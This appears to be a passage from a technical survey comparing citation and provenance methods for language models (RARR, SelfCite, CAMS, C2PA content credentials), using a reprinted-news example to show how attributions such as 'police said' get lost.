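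Such a system can mistake a later outlet for the original one. PaLM had correctly written that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, which airs reruns, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV.

In the Eastmere case, RARR might generate the question of whether the man reached for a weapon. The Courier's page reports that he did, so the system would leave the sentence unchanged and attach the page as evidence. Gao and colleagues leave it to users to decide which sources to trust, and note that they can limit the search to chosen sources. A cautious user who limited it to newspapers would exclude the police website, the only page that shows where the account began.

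### Scoring a citation by removing the text

Human ratings are expensive, so Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, had the model score its own citations instead. Let r be a sentence in the answer, C all the text that the model received, and E the part that it cites for r. The software calculates how probable the model finds r under different inputs:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

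hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model would have been unlikely to write the sentence without the cited text. The hold is high if the cited text is enough on its own. When the two are added, the term for the full input cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The Eastmere answer from the discussion of citation tests shows what this rewards. All three papers printed the claim about the weapon, but only the Herald printed the paragraph about the man's condition. The probabilities here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

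| Sentence and citation | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man's condition, citing the Courier | 0.02 | 0.40 | −3.0 |
| Man's condition, citing the Herald | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Weapon, citing the Courier | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weapon, citing all three papers | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

The reward detects the wrong link under the sentence about the man's condition. But for the sentence about the weapon, reprints cause the same problem as in tests that remove one document at a time, and citing all of them earns the highest reward. Removing copies before the model reads them would solve this, because citing the one remaining article would earn the full 3.0.

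Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In the simpler one, the model proposes ten citations for each sentence and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In the other, they took two versions of each of 2,000 answers, one with the original citations and one with the higher-scoring citations selected this way, and trained the model to favor the second.

The starting model had 8 billion parameters and had already trained on annotated citations. Its citation F1 on a benchmark of long documents was 73.8 out of 100. Choosing among ten candidates raised it to 77.5, further training raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. GPT-4o judged the citations, so these gains depend on the same kind of automatic judge that showed weaknesses in the tests of citation verifiers.

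The better-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. On one set of questions, training reached an F1 of 71.5 when the researchers balanced the lengths and only 60.5 when they didn't. The training is also easy to overdo. Using 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lowered the score from 71.5 to 64.4, about where it had started.

SelfCite discourages post-rationalised citations, which point to pages that played no part in the answer. It doesn't help when the model omits who made a claim, because its reward compares citations for a sentence the model has already written. A developer could add a reward for keeping attributions such as "police said", perhaps using model judges like those that found claim laundering in news summaries.

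### Building a summary from claims

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, changes the order of work. His system, CAMS, records where each claim came from before it writes anything:

1. A language model splits every article into single claims and copies the exact words on which each rests. Software finds those words in the article and stores their position. If it can't find them, it discards the claim.
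2. Software groups claims that mean the same thing, using an entailment model to check that each follows from the other. It also marks pairs that contradict each other.
3. A selection program scores the groups and picks the most important and best-supported ones, with a penalty for repeating what it has already picked.
4. The language model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with the labels of the groups it used. Software turns the labels into links to the stored words.
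5. An entailment model checks that the linked words support the whole sentence and each fact in it. The system tries to repair a failed sentence at most twice, then deletes it.

Every remaining sentence therefore links to specific words in an article. Guan notes that those words may still not support the sentence, because any of the models involved can make a mistake.

His main example is a drug recall. One article reported that "the company said" the impurity came from an outside supplier of solvent. Another reported that investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration had traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. An ordinary summary by a language model described "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and left out the investigators' finding. The summary cited three paragraphs of the first article.

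Guan uses the case to illustrate imprecise links and a hidden disagreement, but it is also an example of source laundering. The company's explanation, which blamed someone else, became a plain statement of fact, and a public authority's rival account disappeared. CAMS stored the two claims separately, each with its original wording, and marked them as contradictory. Its policy is to include both sides of such a conflict.

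The table compares CAMS with an ordinary cited summary and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects source passages before writing.

| Measure | Ordinary summary | Attribute First | CAMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations that support the sentence | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Conflicts between articles that the summary shows | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
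| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |
| Computing cost, relative to an ordinary summary | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

The human figures come from three graduate students who judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them. Their judgments support the automatic scores, which matters because CAMS filters its own output with entailment models similar to those used for scoring. CAMS takes 65 seconds longer than an ordinary summary, so it saves time overall once a reader checks about three claims. The delay is therefore worthwhile for an editor but not for somebody skimming the news.

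When Guan kept the claims but added the citations after writing, 79 percent of the citations still supported their sentences, so recording the source first wasn't the main reason for the accuracy. However, 11 percent of sentences then had no citation.

CAMS gives a group a higher importance score when more articles support it, but it doesn't check whether those articles copied each other. The police account in Eastmere would score higher because of its three reprints, while an interview with the shopkeeper would count once. In one of the system's headline results, CAMS found 64 percent of the multiple sources behind a claim, compared with 38 percent for Attribute First, but this measure also counts articles rather than independent reports.

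The other weakness is that the entailment model may ignore attributions such as "police said". Strictly, "the company said the impurity came from a supplier" doesn't contradict the investigators' finding, because the company may have said so and been wrong. The model gave a contradiction a probability of 0.91, so it apparently ignored "the company said". This was useful in the recall, where it exposed the dispute. But a model that ignores attributions might also group "Police said he reached for a weapon" with "He reached for a weapon", and the system could then state the claim without attributing it to the police.

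### Labels that travel with the text

All these methods start with whatever the newspaper printed. If the police or the agency labelled the text themselves, the attribution wouldn't depend on an editor keeping two words. The best-known format for such labels comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a digitally signed package, called a manifest, that contains statements about a file's history. The Eastmere press office could in principle sign its release this way.

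Provenance data is hard to keep attached to text because people copy the words without the file. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three places for a manifest, and each can fail in an obvious way.

| Where the manifest goes | What would lose it |
| --- | --- |
| Invisible characters after the last word | Cutting the last paragraph, or retrieving a passage from the middle |
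| A block in a comment or in the file's opening lines | Copying only the visible article |
| The head of a web page, which browsers don't display | Extracting the article's text for training or retrieval |

The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but C2PA's specification reserves them for cases where no other method is feasible, according to the software documentation *c2pa_unstructured_text*. Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that using the characters this way breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for representing characters on computers. The scheme encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 characters intended for selecting variants of other characters.

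The Courier and the Echo cut the last paragraph of the agency's article, so they would probably have cut the invisible characters with it. Even if the characters survived, an edited article would fail the check because the signature covers the original wording. Each newspaper would have to sign a new manifest that referred to the police one. A language model's rewrite is new text with no manifest.

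C2PA also allows publishers to keep manifests in a separate repository, so a newspaper can't delete them by accident. Software would then have to match the Courier's article to the police entry, which is easy if the article is a verbatim copy but about as hard as any other copy detection if someone has reworded it.

A valid signature could make source laundering worse. The news industry's standards body, IPTC, keeps a list of verified news publishers, which lets software confirm that a publisher issued an item and that nobody has altered it since. IPTC's *Media Provenance* says that the list verifies the publisher's identity, not the truth of the content. The Courier could validly sign an article after its editor had cut "police said". A chatbot that treated the signature as evidence of independent reporting would then trust the reprint more.

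News agencies already send their articles with structured data. IPTC's ninjs format can list the people, places and subjects relevant to a story and link related items, so an agency could package the police release with its article. Listing the police only as relevant wouldn't show whether they were the source of the story or its subject. Someone also has to fill in the labels. In one run of an IPTC tool that checks photographs on news sites, none of five images from IPTC's own site had an entry in the "Source" field.

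The labels that European law requires on AI text won't help, because they don't name the original source. A label reaches a chatbot's reader only if the search software keeps it, checks it and passes the signer's name to the model along with the text.

### The methods applied to Eastmere

Suppose again that the Courier and the Echo have cut "police said" and the Herald has kept it. A chatbot writes "The man had reached for a weapon" and links to the Courier.

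| Method | What the reader would probably see |
| --- | --- |
| Document names in training | The same sentence, with the title of a newspaper article |
| GopherCite | The same sentence, with the Courier's exact words |
| RARR | The same sentence, with a page that agrees |
| SelfCite | The same sentence, with links to all three papers |
| CAMS | Links to the exact words in all three papers, and "police said" if the system uses the Herald's version |
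| Signed police release | The police named as the source, if the label survives and the software uses it |

The first four can all cite a page correctly without showing that the claim came from the police. They record the page where a sentence appeared, but aren't instructed to record who made the claim or where the text originated. Other remedies can also leave the source unidentified. Training a model to discount repetition stops three reprints from outweighing the shopkeeper's account, but doesn't reveal who made the claim. An instruction to preserve named sources works only on text that still names them.

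A system like CAMS could also store the speaker and the earliest known document with every claim. If only one version in a chain of copies names a speaker, the system should keep that speaker for every copy. In Eastmere, the Herald's "police said" would then apply to the Courier and the Echo, and the answer could read "Police said the man had reached for a weapon, in a statement that three papers carried".

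The rule should apply only to copied claims. A reporter who has watched a recording of the shooting can write "The man reached for a weapon" without crediting the police, and crediting them would hide the reporter's independent confirmation. Copy detectors judge whole articles, but the software would have to separate copied claims from confirmed ones within an article, which is harder.

If all three papers had cut the words, the system could not recover them, however it combined their articles. It would need the agency's original, the police release or a label that had survived the editing. Searching for the release would often be simplest, since police forces post many of their statements on their own websites.
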